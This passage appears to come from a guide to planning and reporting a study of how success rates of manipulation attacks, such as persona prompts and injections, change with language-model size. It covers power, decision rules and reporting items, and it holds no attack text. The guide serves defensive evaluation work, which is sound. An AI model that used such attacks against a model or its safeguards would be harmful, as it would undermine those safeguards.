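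The result is the average of the 300 slopes, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √300. Each base prompt contributes one slope, so this standard error already accounts for the repeats, the controls and the use of the same prompts on every model. Correcting for judge error adds some uncertainty, which the final interval should include.

Before that correction, and under the assumptions of the earlier table, the plan has 80% power to detect a steady change of about 8.6 points between the smallest and largest models. If success rates for the same prompt are uncorrelated between cells, the smallest detectable change rises to about 11 points. Within a single kind of attack, which has only 75 prompts, it is about 17 points, so separate results for persona prompts or injections will be much less certain.

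The published plan should also state which results would support which conclusion. For example, if a difference under 10 points wouldn't affect anyone's choice of model:

- If the 95% interval for the change from smallest to largest excludes zero, the effect of manipulation changes with size in this family.
- If the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points, any steady change is too small to matter in practice.
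- If neither holds, the test is inconclusive.

The first two conditions can both hold, which would mean the change is real but unimportant. If there is no change, the plan has about a 90% chance of meeting the second condition. A non-significant result alone would not justify the conclusion that the second condition supports.

In secondary analyses, the researcher can compare the ten pairs of sizes with Shaffer's procedure and repeat the main test on the log-odds scale. For the log-odds test, NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression for outcomes such as yes or no that gives each prompt its own level of difficulty. The researcher should also plot all five effects, because fitting a straight line can miss a pattern in which a family's middle sizes are the most vulnerable.

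The interval describes how the result might change with other prompts, not with other models. For a claim about model size in general, it is therefore better to collect the next 9,000 responses from a second model family before adding prompts to the first.

The published report should include:

- the exact models, dates, settings and safeguards;
- the numbers of base prompts, independent templates, repeats and models, each stated separately;
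- the manipulative and control rates for every model, with intervals, as well as the differences between them;
- where the attacks came from, and which models their authors practised on;
- the judge, the scoring cutoff, and the judge's error rates for each model and version;
- every comparison the researchers made, including those that found nothing, and any departure from the published plan;
- the number of empty, cut-off or missing replies, and how the analysis treated them;
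- the score for every response, with any working attack text withheld, so that others can recompute the intervals.
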